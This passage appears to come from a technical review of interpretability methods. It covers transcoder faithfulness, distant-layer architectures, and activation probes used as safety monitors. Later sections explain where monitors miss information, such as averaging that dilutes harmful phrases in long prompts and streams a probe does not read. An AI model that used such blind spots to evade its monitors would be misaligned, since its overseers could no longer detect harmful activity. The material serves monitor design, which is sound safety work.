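Attribution graphs include the information that attention heads move between tokens but take as given which tokens the heads attend to. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this makes the graph almost useless. One such prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". But it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it, which is the pattern an induction head detects.

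Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the options, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers found by other means that features marking the correct option were crucial, probably because they drew attention to it.

This limitation matters for judging locality because some long-range links in traced circuits work by directing attention. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, a few heads change which name later heads attend to. With attention frozen, a change in the earlier heads' signal could not redirect the later heads, so the graph would contain no link for this effect. Counting long and short links in an attribution graph therefore misses links that work by directing attention, whichever kind of transcoder the analyst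 uses. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a version of circuit tracing that includes attention.

Error terms can also hide a mechanism. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Disguised requests are among the inputs a safety monitor most needs to handle, and they are unlike the text transcoders usually train on.

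### Image models and single neurons

In a 2026 experiment on image models, CLTs were no better than PLTs at replacing MLPs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues) studied CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra class token gathers information about the whole image. The table gives classification accuracy after the researchers replaced all 12 MLPs, either for every token or only for the class token.

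| Image set | Original model | All tokens: PLTs / CLT | Class token only: PLTs / CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% / 51.12% | 61.40% / 61.74% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% / 39.12% | 43.22% / 43.36% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% / 68.90% | 80.46% / 80.86% |

Classification accuracy was slightly lower with the CLT when it replaced the MLPs for every token, and slightly higher when it replaced them only for the class token. This suggests that a good replacement doesn't always need the extra decoders. It is consistent with Anthropic's results, because classification accuracy doesn't measure the length of paths or the share of influence that runs through errors.

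Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much each layer's features contributed to the CLT's reconstructions. For patches, most of each reconstruction came from features at the same layer, with a little from nearby layers. For the class token, it came from many layers. To check these scores, they removed the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the final MLP's reconstruction, which cut ImageNet-100 accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%. Keeping only the four highest-scoring layers left accuracy at 80.56%. This confirms that the scores identify the important parts of the reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the model's own final MLP relies on those layers, since the experiment changed only what the CLT contributed.

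*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open PLTs for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of single MLP neurons, with cosine similarities above about 0.7 in both their input and output directions. These features were a minority of each dictionary, but they were active so often that they accounted for around half of all feature activity in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

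The neuron features also accounted for most of the PLTs' faithfulness. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small input changes affected the outputs of the MLP and the PLT. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole PLT and its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features. The neuron features were more stable as well. Two PLTs with about 260,000 features each, trained from different random starting points, shared only about 20,400 features, of which some 12,600 were neuron features.

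PLTs still have some advantages over neurons. They reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately, and they have features for specific two-word phrases that almost no single neuron detects. But if the most faithful features copy neurons, much of an MLP's computation may be easiest to describe within its own layer.

In a preliminary check on two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that wrote more to later layers were less like any neuron in their own layer (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). Features unlike any neuron generally had over 80% of their decoders' squared length in later layers. They thought this, together with the PLT results, suggested that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's own computation.

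A faithful CLT could also produce this correlation. If several layers compute a feature jointly, which is the case CLTs were partly designed for, then no single neuron should match that feature, and the feature should write to several layers. Nanda and Lindsey, writing for the joint project, list what cross-layer connections correspond to in the model as an open question. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training a CLT on a model whose steps they already know.

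## When cross-layer transcoders skip steps the model takes

The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network reaches its answer in two steps, one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder trained on it reproduced every output perfectly, but in one step. The researchers argue that the usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts. They also found signs of them in language models, though the evidence is weaker because nobody knows the true steps those models take.

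### A network with known steps

The network has two MLP layers, no attention, and a residual stream that both layers add to. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer writes four values into their own slots in the stream,

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

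and the second layer writes one more:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer writes 1 only if both pairs differ.

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the first layer computes e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. If d changes to −1, h and i both fall to 0.

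The second layer never reads a, b, c or d. Without the first layer, it would write ReLU(−1) = 0 for both inputs, so the interaction term between the two layers is 1 in slot i for the first input.

### One answer, two explanations

The researchers recorded what went into and came out of each MLP for all 16 possible inputs, then trained a set of PLTs and a CLT with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. In the PLTs, the second layer's features read only slots e to h and were active only when the whole expression was true, which matches the network.

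With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. It reconstructed the second layer's output entirely from the first-layer features, which worked as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the unwanted output.

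A simplified feature shows how this can work. For the input traced above, a − b − c + d equals 4, and for every other input it is at most 2. A first-layer feature that computes this sum and is active only above 3 is therefore active only for that input. With decoder weights of 1/4, it can write 1 into e and h at the first layer and 1 into i at the second. All three values are correct, but the transcoder produces i without any feature reading e or h.

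As with the Copenhagen features, the two explanations make different predictions when we intervene on the network. Suppose we clear slots e and h just before the second layer runs. The network then computes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The PLTs also predict 0, but the CLT still predicts 1. When the researchers cut the connection between the two MLPs, the network failed, as the two-step account predicts.

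In this network the CLT skips only one step. In a deeper model, it could similarly replace a chain of twenty steps between neighbouring layers with a single link from the start of the chain to its end. Short paths in a CLT's graph are therefore not by themselves evidence of long-range links in the model.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT needs a first-layer feature anyway to reconstruct e and h. It can then produce i by giving that feature a second decoder or by activating another feature in the second layer. The extra decoder adds less to the standard penalty than another feature would, because the penalty uses the length of a feature's decoders concatenated into one vector. If a feature has N decoders of length 1, the concatenated length is √N, whereas N separate features with one such decoder each would have a total length of N. For 16 layers, that is 4 instead of 16, and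 the sixteenth decoder adds only about 0.13. If training instead fixes the number of active features and doesn't penalise decoder length, extra decoders add no penalty.

The researchers thought the most promising remedy to try first was adding up the decoder lengths at each layer, as crosscoders do. Hansen had already tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* covers CLTs for the two smallest base models in that family, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

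The toy network suggests why the change might have so little effect. Suppose the first-layer feature writes 1 into both e and h, so its decoder has length √2, and that writing 1 into i takes a decoder of length 1. The next table gives the penalty for each explanation of the traced input, with all activations and constants set to 1.

| Penalty | Shortcut: one feature writes e, h and i | Two steps: a second feature writes i |
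|---|---|---|
| Joined length | 1.73 | 2.41 |
| Summed lengths | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| tanh of joined length | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| tanh of summed lengths | 0.98 | 1.65 |

By itself, summing the decoder lengths only makes the penalties for the two explanations equal, so training still doesn't favor the true one. Hansen also kept the tanh function, which penalizes one strong feature less than two moderate ones however the lengths are combined, so most of the difference in penalty remains. Hansen's experiment was informal and looked at the spread of features, not at whether circuits were faithful. It also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made the penalty harder to calibrate.

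Lindsey and colleagues note that, in crosscoders, the joined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, so developers have a reason to keep it.

Shortcuts also become harder as the computation grows. To check ten pairs instead of two, the network would need 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, but a lookup table would need a feature for each of the 1,024 input combinations that make the expression true. Such a table would soon become impractical as more pairs were added. The researchers acknowledge that larger problems may force a CLT to learn the real steps. However, a CLT only has to cover the combinations that are common in its training text, and the largest CLTs have millions of features.

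### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If CLTs favour shortcuts, their early features should contribute more than those of PLTs. To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. They trained the PLTs for all layers together to keep the two set-ups as similar as possible. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number was similar at every layer in the PLTs.

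This result may not hold for other CLTs. The joint project introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reports nearly the opposite in its own CLT training, with later layers generally using more features until a sharp drop in the last few. A concentration of features in early layers would also be ambiguous, since CLTs are supposed to merge repeated content into early features.

The researchers then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT and a public set of PLTs. For each layer, they added up the positive contributions to the top prediction. All layers contributed about equally with the PLTs, but nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT. The prompts included memorised text, sentences written for the purpose and random text from the internet. The researchers report 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another.

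Part of this contrast comes from how the graphs assign credit. The link weights that Ameisen and colleagues defined credit layer 1 for a feature that reads the residual stream there, even if the feature helps reconstruct the output of layer 20's MLP. The totals would therefore lean towards early layers even if the CLT had merged only true repetitions. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so differences in training could contribute to the contrast.

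### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The researchers found a sharper disagreement in one example. The MIT licence, which is common in open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The PLTs' graph has two groups of late features that together produce this word. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction. The CLT's graph has a feature for saying "sell" and one for the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify tokens or are active on almost any text. This looks like pure memorisation. The researchers found no CLT counterpart to the present-tense group.

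That group of features was active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without them. Steering the model modestly against these features changed "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". Experiments like these do not depend entirely on the transcoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the response comes from the original model, so a transcoder that is a bad substitute for that model would tend to predict effects that fail to appear.

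The intervention shows that Gemma's output is sensitive to these directions in text unrelated to the MIT licence. It is weaker evidence that Gemma computes "sell" by this route. The researchers steered features in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last. Steering that close to the output could change a verb's form even if the model normally chose that form another way. The feature could also be missing only from this particular CLT. The researchers say that Gemma may use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate steps would be artifacts of the PLTs.

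### PLTs can invent features too

A per-layer transcoder has less freedom than a cross-layer transcoder, because its features can use only the state at their own layer and it must match the model's output after each layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. But the paper also shows that a transcoder for a single layer can still compute that layer's output differently from the model.

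In Olah's example, the model computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned exactly these two terms for each coordinate. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorised this input by learning an extra feature that detected it and produced its whole output at once, although the model had memorised nothing.

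This happens for the same reason as in the Boolean network. Handling the repeated input faithfully takes three features with a total decoder length of 3, while a single special-purpose feature has a decoder length of √3, or about 1.73. Olah found that special-purpose features appeared when repetition and the pressure for sparsity were jointly high enough.

This finding is a reason to doubt the CLT's account of the MIT licence, because the licence appears in a great many software projects and text repeated that often could produce a false memorisation feature. PLTs trained on the same text would also be at risk, so a disagreement between the two types of transcoder doesn't show which is right.

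The model's own neurons might help, because they are already part of the model and don't have to be learned by a separate training procedure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and use them to trace circuits. In the Boolean network, this method would show that the second layer's neuron is active and trace its input to e and h. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that replacement models made from a small set of active neurons, with a fitted linear correction, matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. The neuron-based models reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately, so part of what transcoders reconstruct apparently has little effect on predictions. In the licence example, researchers could check whether neurons in the middle and late layers carry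 the present-tense step and whether silencing them changes the prediction.

### If the outputs agree, does the route matter?

Some readers objected that an explanation with the wrong steps is harmful only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. They suggested testing this by giving the Boolean network values other than 1 and −1. The simplified feature from earlier fails this test. If we double the traced input to (2, −2, −2, 2), the network computes e = 3, h = 3 and i = 5. The feature's sum is 8, so it writes 2 into each of those slots. An explanation with the true two steps would correctly give i = 5.

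Lange, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but argued that this isn't enough. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses long multiplication give the same answer for every pair of numbers, but they compute it differently. For the same reason, Lange rejected the idea that a one-layer CLT could be faithful to the Boolean network, even though a single MLP could compute the same function.

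A monitor that only has to predict correctly could use either program, but circuit analysis requires the steps the model actually takes. Clearing slots e and h distinguishes the two explanations even on one of the original 16 inputs, so tests that change the model's internal values can reveal differences that don't show up when testing new inputs.

As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which measures how much each output changes when each input undergoes a very small change of this kind. In the absolute-value example, this removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because superposition would blur the Jacobian. In the Boolean network, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount when the expression is true, but it has no effect in the CLT, so a similar comparison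 would expose the shortcut.

### Breaking the handoff

CLTs are meant to merge features that several layers compute jointly, but not separate steps. To tell these cases apart, the researchers propose removing what the earlier layer wrote from the later layer's input, while leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. The later layer should still do its part if the layers were computing a shared feature in parallel, but should fail if it was using an intermediate result from the earlier layer.

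Deleting the earlier layer altogether is less informative. The table compares three cases. In the first, layer 11 writes 0.6 units of a feature and layer 12 writes 0.4, both from earlier information. The second is the Boolean network. In the third, layer 12 amplifies the feature by adding two-thirds of the amount it reads, as may happen in the chain of Copenhagen features from the previous section.

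| Case | Normal result | Handoff broken | Earlier layer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Two-step circuit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplification | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Deletion always reduces the result, but breaking the handoff reduces it only when the later layer depends on the earlier one. For two neighbouring layers, the reduction from breaking the handoff is the interaction term from the first section, measured along one feature's direction.

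To distinguish amplification from a two-step circuit, the researchers also suggest checking whether the earlier and later layers write in very different directions. If they do, the earlier write is probably a separate intermediate result rather than a weaker version of the same feature. But features can change direction from layer to layer while keeping their meaning, so a difference in direction isn't conclusive in a language model.

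The same approach can test a long link in a CLT's graph. Suppose the graph connects a feature at layer 3 to the output of layer 30's MLP. An analyst can remove the relevant part of layer 3's write from layer 30's input alone. If layer 30's output changes, the model has a direct long-range link. If the output changes only when that part is removed from the whole stream, the influence passes through the layers between. In the Boolean network, each value has its own slot, so it is easy to remove. In a language model, the analyst has to find the right direction to remove, and the altered state may be unlike any the later layer normally receives.

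### Limiting how far a feature can write

Another proposed remedy is a local CLT, in which each feature can write only to a few following layers, such as the next five. This would prevent a single feature from skipping most of the model. It would also take much less computation, since an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. The researchers had not tested the idea, and the joint project lists a limited writing range among its open questions, mainly as a way to save computation.

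A local CLT could still skip steps within its range. The shortcut in the Boolean network spans only two neighbouring layers, so any range that lets a feature write beyond its own layer would allow the shortcut. The crosscoder experiment with windows of different widths found no natural window size. And if a feature lasts for 30 layers, a local CLT has to represent it as a series of shorter features, which brings back some of the duplication that CLTs were designed to remove.

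Limiting the dictionary this way would also tend to make paths in the graphs look more local, whether or not the model's own computation had short steps. With a range of five layers, no feature could directly reconstruct an MLP's output twenty layers later, though features could still affect distant layers through the residual stream.

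## Models built with direct links between distant layers

In a standard transformer, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, but only as one running sum in which every output has a weight of 1. Some newer designs vary how much of each earlier output a layer receives, and others split the residual stream into several parallel streams. Models trained with these designs favour recent layers but keep some distant links, and most of the designs predict text better than a standard transformer, which suggests that distant links have some value.

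### Choosing among earlier outputs

Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, added an averaging step after each transformer block (attention and MLP together). If X_i is the output of block i and X_0 is the token's starting vector, the next block receives

Y_i = α_(i,0) X_0 + α_(i,1) X_1 + ... + α_(i,i) X_i.

The model learns the weights α, which can be negative and are the same for every text. Training starts with a weight of 1 on the latest output and 0 on the others, so the model starts as a standard transformer.

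In models with 48 and 72 blocks, the largest weights were on the latest output, the few blocks before it and the starting vector. Late blocks gave the starting vector a negative weight, perhaps to remove the current token before predicting the next one. Most of the other weights were small, but perplexity rose sharply when the researchers set more than about 15% of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest. The large weight on the latest output is not evidence of functional locality, because that output is the whole running state and still contains what earlier blocks wrote.

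Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let layers choose among the separate writes. They count each attention part and each MLP as a layer, and replace the running sum with

h_l = Σ_(i<l) α_(i→l) v_i,

where v_0 is the starting vector and v_i is what layer i wrote. To set the weights, layer l scores each v_i against a learned vector of its own, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If the scores for the starting vector and two writes are 1, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The weights therefore depend on the text. All sources have equal weight when training begins, so any preference for recent layers is learned.

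*Depth Memory* (2026) explains that this design has to keep every earlier layer's output in memory while the model runs. A version that uses less memory adds up the outputs within each group of consecutive layers, and later layers select from the group totals.

The Kimi Team examined how much weight each layer gave to earlier outputs in a model with 16 attention layers and 16 MLPs. On average, each layer gave the most weight to its immediate predecessor. The starting vector kept some weight throughout, especially in attention layers, and a few layers drew heavily on much earlier ones. MLPs relied more on recent outputs than attention layers did. The team published the weights as colour maps without numerical values, so the exact split between near and distant layers isn't known. The weights also don't fully measure influence, since a long output vector with a small weight can contribute more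 than a short one with a large weight.

### Access to recent layers alone

The Kimi Team also compared several designs in models of this size, using the same training budget for each. Lower loss is better.

| Design | What a layer can read | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Fixed sum of all earlier writes | 1.766 |
| DenseFormer | Earlier blocks' outputs, with fixed learned weights | 1.767 |
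| Attention Residuals, recent only | Last eight writes and the starting vector | 1.764 |
| Attention Residuals, fixed weights | All earlier writes, with the same weights for every text | 1.749 |
| Hyper-connections (DeepSeek's version) | Several parallel streams | 1.747 |
| Attention Residuals, groups of four | Totals for groups of layers | 1.746 |
| Attention Residuals, full | All earlier writes | 1.737 |

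Choosing among all earlier writes reduced the loss by 0.029, but choosing among only the last eight and the starting vector reduced it by 0.002. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on writes from more than eight layers back. Pagliardini and colleagues found something similar with a 48-block model, which had a perplexity of 17.84, compared with 18.61 for a standard transformer. When the model had access to only the last four blocks and the starting vector, its perplexity was 18.28. A version that averaged only after every fifth block, and used only every fourth earlier output, reached 17.87 with far fewer connections.

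However, the recent-only model had about the same loss as the standard transformer, despite having only short links apart from its access to the starting vector. After eight layers, a write is out of reach unless another layer writes the content again, so the model is otherwise local by construction. Relaying information in short steps seems able to work as well as leaving it in a running sum, although the learned weights may have made up for some of what the model lost.

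The two teams disagree about DenseFormer, which brought no gain in the Kimi Team's test. The Kimi Team take this as a sign that weights need to depend on the text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because their own method reduced the loss by 0.017 with fixed weights. It could also matter that DenseFormer averages running states instead of separate writes, or that Pagliardini and colleagues tested much deeper models.

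The Kimi Team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, using groups of six layers. It scored higher than a standard version on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (44.4 versus 36.9), and on a mathematics test (57.1 versus 53.5). The gain on MMLU was smaller (74.6 versus 73.5), and the two models scored the same on the harder MMLU-Pro. For smaller models, the team estimated that a standard transformer would need 1.25 times as much training computation to match the grouped version's loss.

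### Several residual streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, give each token n parallel streams, which start as identical copies. If X_l is a matrix with one stream per row, each attention part or MLP updates it by

X_(l+1) = M_l X_l + w_l g_l(r_l X_l).

The n read weights in r_l combine the streams into one input for the layer, and the n write weights in w_l spread the layer's output over the streams. The matrix M_l mixes the streams. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this is the standard residual formula.

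Suppose there are two streams, one holding the number 4 and the other holding 1. A layer reads only the first stream, doubles its number and adds the result, 8, to the second. Without mixing, the streams then hold 4 and 9, and a much later layer can still read the 4 by itself. In a standard transformer, the layer would have added its output to the 4.

Zhu and colleagues unrolled the formula to find how much each earlier write contributed to each layer's input in a model with about a billion parameters. Layers generally relied on a few close predecessors, and most also drew on the very first layers. Attention outputs from the lower part of the model rarely contributed much to layers far ahead, while MLP outputs contributed over longer distances. Layer 12 received very little from layer 11, so the two could almost have run in parallel. The inputs to neighbouring layers were also much less similar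 than in a standard transformer, so the high similarity in standard transformers is partly due to their architecture.

Using one stream with learned weights did not improve performance, but using several did. With four streams, a 7-billion-parameter model's average test score rose from 70.1 to 71.0. In another model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge rose from 41.8% to 47.8%.

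Mixing the streams at every layer can make training unstable. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that the combined mixing matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. In their manifold-constrained hyper-connections, developed at DeepSeek, each mixing matrix must have no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns must add up to 1. For example, if two streams hold 4 and 9, and each keeps 75% of its own value and takes 25% of the other's, they become 5.25 and 7.75, and the total is still 13. This constraint cut the largest amplification to about 1.6. The model's loss was 0.021 lower than with a standard residual stream, and its GSM8K score rose from 46.7 to 53.8. Training took 6.7% longer.

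DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms that its V4 models use this design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the grouped form of Attention Residuals, with eight layers per group.

### Do models use all their streams?

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained four-stream models with 0.12 and 0.36 billion parameters and found that they came to rely mainly on one stream. In the smaller model, a single stream soon supplied most of what each layer read and received most of what it wrote. That stream also grew much larger than the others. A crosscoder trained on all four streams placed most features in the same stream from layer 4 onwards.

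Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that the imbalance reinforces itself, because a stream with a small early advantage receives more writes, grows, and then contributes more to later inputs. Using more streams reduced the imbalance, but it remained even with 16. When they let the model scale each copy of the starting vector slightly differently, the imbalance shrank and perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the smaller model.

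The streams also mixed little after the first few layers. The team trained versions in which five of every six mixing matrices kept the streams separate. On text like the training data, perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one. But on a different collection of web text, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found no single dominant stream in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention part or MLP used about two streams, but which ones depended on depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source at 32 of the 44 places where the first 22 layers read, while streams 2 and 3 were the main source at 36 of the 42 places in the remaining layers. Keeping only each token's two largest read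 or write weights at each place raised perplexity by 12 to 14%, so the smaller weights also matter. The difference from the small models could come from size or from training, and no experiment has separated the two.

Zhao and colleagues also switched off mixing in parts of the model. Perplexity rose by 41% when they did this in the first 22 layers, but by only 1.9% when they did it in the rest. So the streams stay mostly separate in the second half, and content moves between them mainly when a layer reads it from one and writes it to another.

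Even streams with similar contents may not be interchangeable. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) removed two streams at a time from a 781-million-parameter model and then restored one. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar contents, but after both were removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

### Do standard models make the same links?

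These designs show that models benefit from the outputs of distant layers when those outputs are easy to access. A standard transformer may still perform the same computation through shorter links, since it learns under different constraints. The recent-only model matched the standard transformer's loss, so quite different patterns of access can lead to similar performance.

Some of the gains may also not come from distant links. The Kimi Team found that their design stopped layers' outputs from growing steadily with depth and spread the training gradient more evenly across layers. Pagliardini and colleagues tested a standard transformer that could rescale its residual connections but had no added connections. Its perplexity was 18.45, about a fifth of DenseFormer's improvement over the standard model.

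Still, three groups using different designs found roughly the same pattern of strong links to recent layers and lasting links to the earliest ones. This fits what Su and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues found when they intervened on standard models, where most interactions were short-range but a few strong direct links were long-range. The agreement makes similar links in standard models more plausible, but only interventions on those models can confirm them.

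### What a monitor has to record

With hyper-connections, state sufficiency holds only for the full set of streams, not for their sum. For example, streams holding 4 and 9 have the same sum as streams holding 9 and 4, but a layer that reads only the first stream gets 4 in one case and 9 in the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four streams of 4,096 numbers per token, so a complete record of one layer has 16,384 numbers per token.

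With Attention Residuals, even a layer's complete input does not determine what later layers compute. Suppose layer 5's input comes only from layer 4's output, and layer 6's input comes only from layer 1's output. Two prompts could then give layer 5 identical inputs and layer 6 different ones. The starting vector and every output so far, for all tokens, together determine the later computation. In the grouped version, the totals for completed groups and the running total for the current group replace the individual outputs. The Kimi Team calculate that storing eight group totals for a prompt of 128,000 tokens takes 15 GB, so keeping such records for later analysis would require a lot of storage.

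Storing layer outputs also makes information harder to erase. In the model that Janiak and colleagues studied, later layers could no longer read what layer 2 had cancelled. With Attention Residuals, later layers could still read it from the stored output of the layer that first wrote it. A probe on the input to the layer just after the cancellation might find nothing, even though the information was still available. For the same reason, an analyst who wants to test a concept by removing it would have to remove it from every stored output. Swapping one layer's states between prompts, as Qasim and colleagues did, might also no longer change the answer.

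A probe on one stream, or on one layer's input, may still detect a known target well. But its developers can no longer assume that everything later layers use passes through the activations it reads. They need to monitor the other streams or stored outputs too, or test whether the target can reach later layers through the ones they leave out. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream, so developers will have to adapt those methods first.

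## Monitors that read one layer, several or all

Monitors differ in how many layers they read. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes read one layer, as does a recent monitor from Reflection AI. Anthropic has tested probes that read every layer, and a 2026 study of deception by AI agents used six layers. A monitor that improves when it reads more layers may be detecting information that no single layer shows, but there are several more ordinary explanations, and these studies don't fully distinguish between these possibilities.

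### The choices behind a probe

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, scores a state h using learned weights w and a constant b:

s = w · h + b.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. To train the probe, developers run the model on labelled text, record its states and, without changing the model, adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as well as possible.

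Developers have to decide which layer to read, which tokens to read, and how to combine the scores. The rule for combining token scores can determine whether a monitor catches a harmful prompt. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful phrase whose ten tokens score 5 each, while the other 990 tokens score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the maximum, 5, catches the phrase but causes false alarms on long text. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of setting off the alarm. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, the harmful phrase still scores 5, but a window with one stray token at 5 and nine at −1 scores only (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4.

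### How far one layer can go

Kramár and colleagues compared rules like these for their mid-layer probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. A linear probe averaged over all tokens had an error of 6.18%, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had 3.53%. The version they selected, which takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, had 2.64%. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same text reduced the error to 2.04%, but at more than 10,000 times the cost.

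The first two probes missed most of the attacks inside very long prompts, and the third caught nearly all of them, even though its training data contained no long prompts. The middle layer already contained the information, but averaging over the whole prompt had diluted it. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare their probes with all-layer probes.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe reads only the state entering block 26, reduces it to 64 features, and uses them to update a small memory at every token. The team trained it on about a million labelled chunks of text, each covering one request, action or explanation. They set a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set. On new transcripts,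 the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless transcripts. Kimi K3, a large Moonshot AI model that read the text instead of activations, caught 72.7% and flagged 5.9%.

The team tried six probe designs at blocks 23, 26 and 30. Three worked best at block 26 and the other three at block 30, so the best layer depended partly on the probe. For some tasks the layer may hardly matter. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) reports consistent accuracy across the layers of GPT-J and Mamba-2 at telling jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from harmless prompts.

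Memory over tokens made a clearer difference. On a version of AUROC restricted to low false-alarm rates, a probe that scored each of Beam's tokens separately reached 0.835 at finding harmful chunks, compared with 0.884 for the probe with memory. The memoryless probe used almost twice as much computation per token, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. The gap was smaller for finding transcripts that contained harm anywhere, at 0.939 without memory and 0.950 with it.

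Changes to the training data had even larger effects. In one matched comparison, labelling separate chunks instead of whole transcripts raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900. With a similar number of chunks, adding real deployment and vendor data to a synthetic training set raised the score on those kinds of text from 0.698 to 0.836. A developer with a weak single-layer probe could therefore try several other changes before reading more layers.

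### Ways to combine layers

The simplest way to use several layers is to train a separate probe on each and average their scores. Another is to join the states into one long vector and train a single probe on it:

s = Σ_l w_l · h_l + b.

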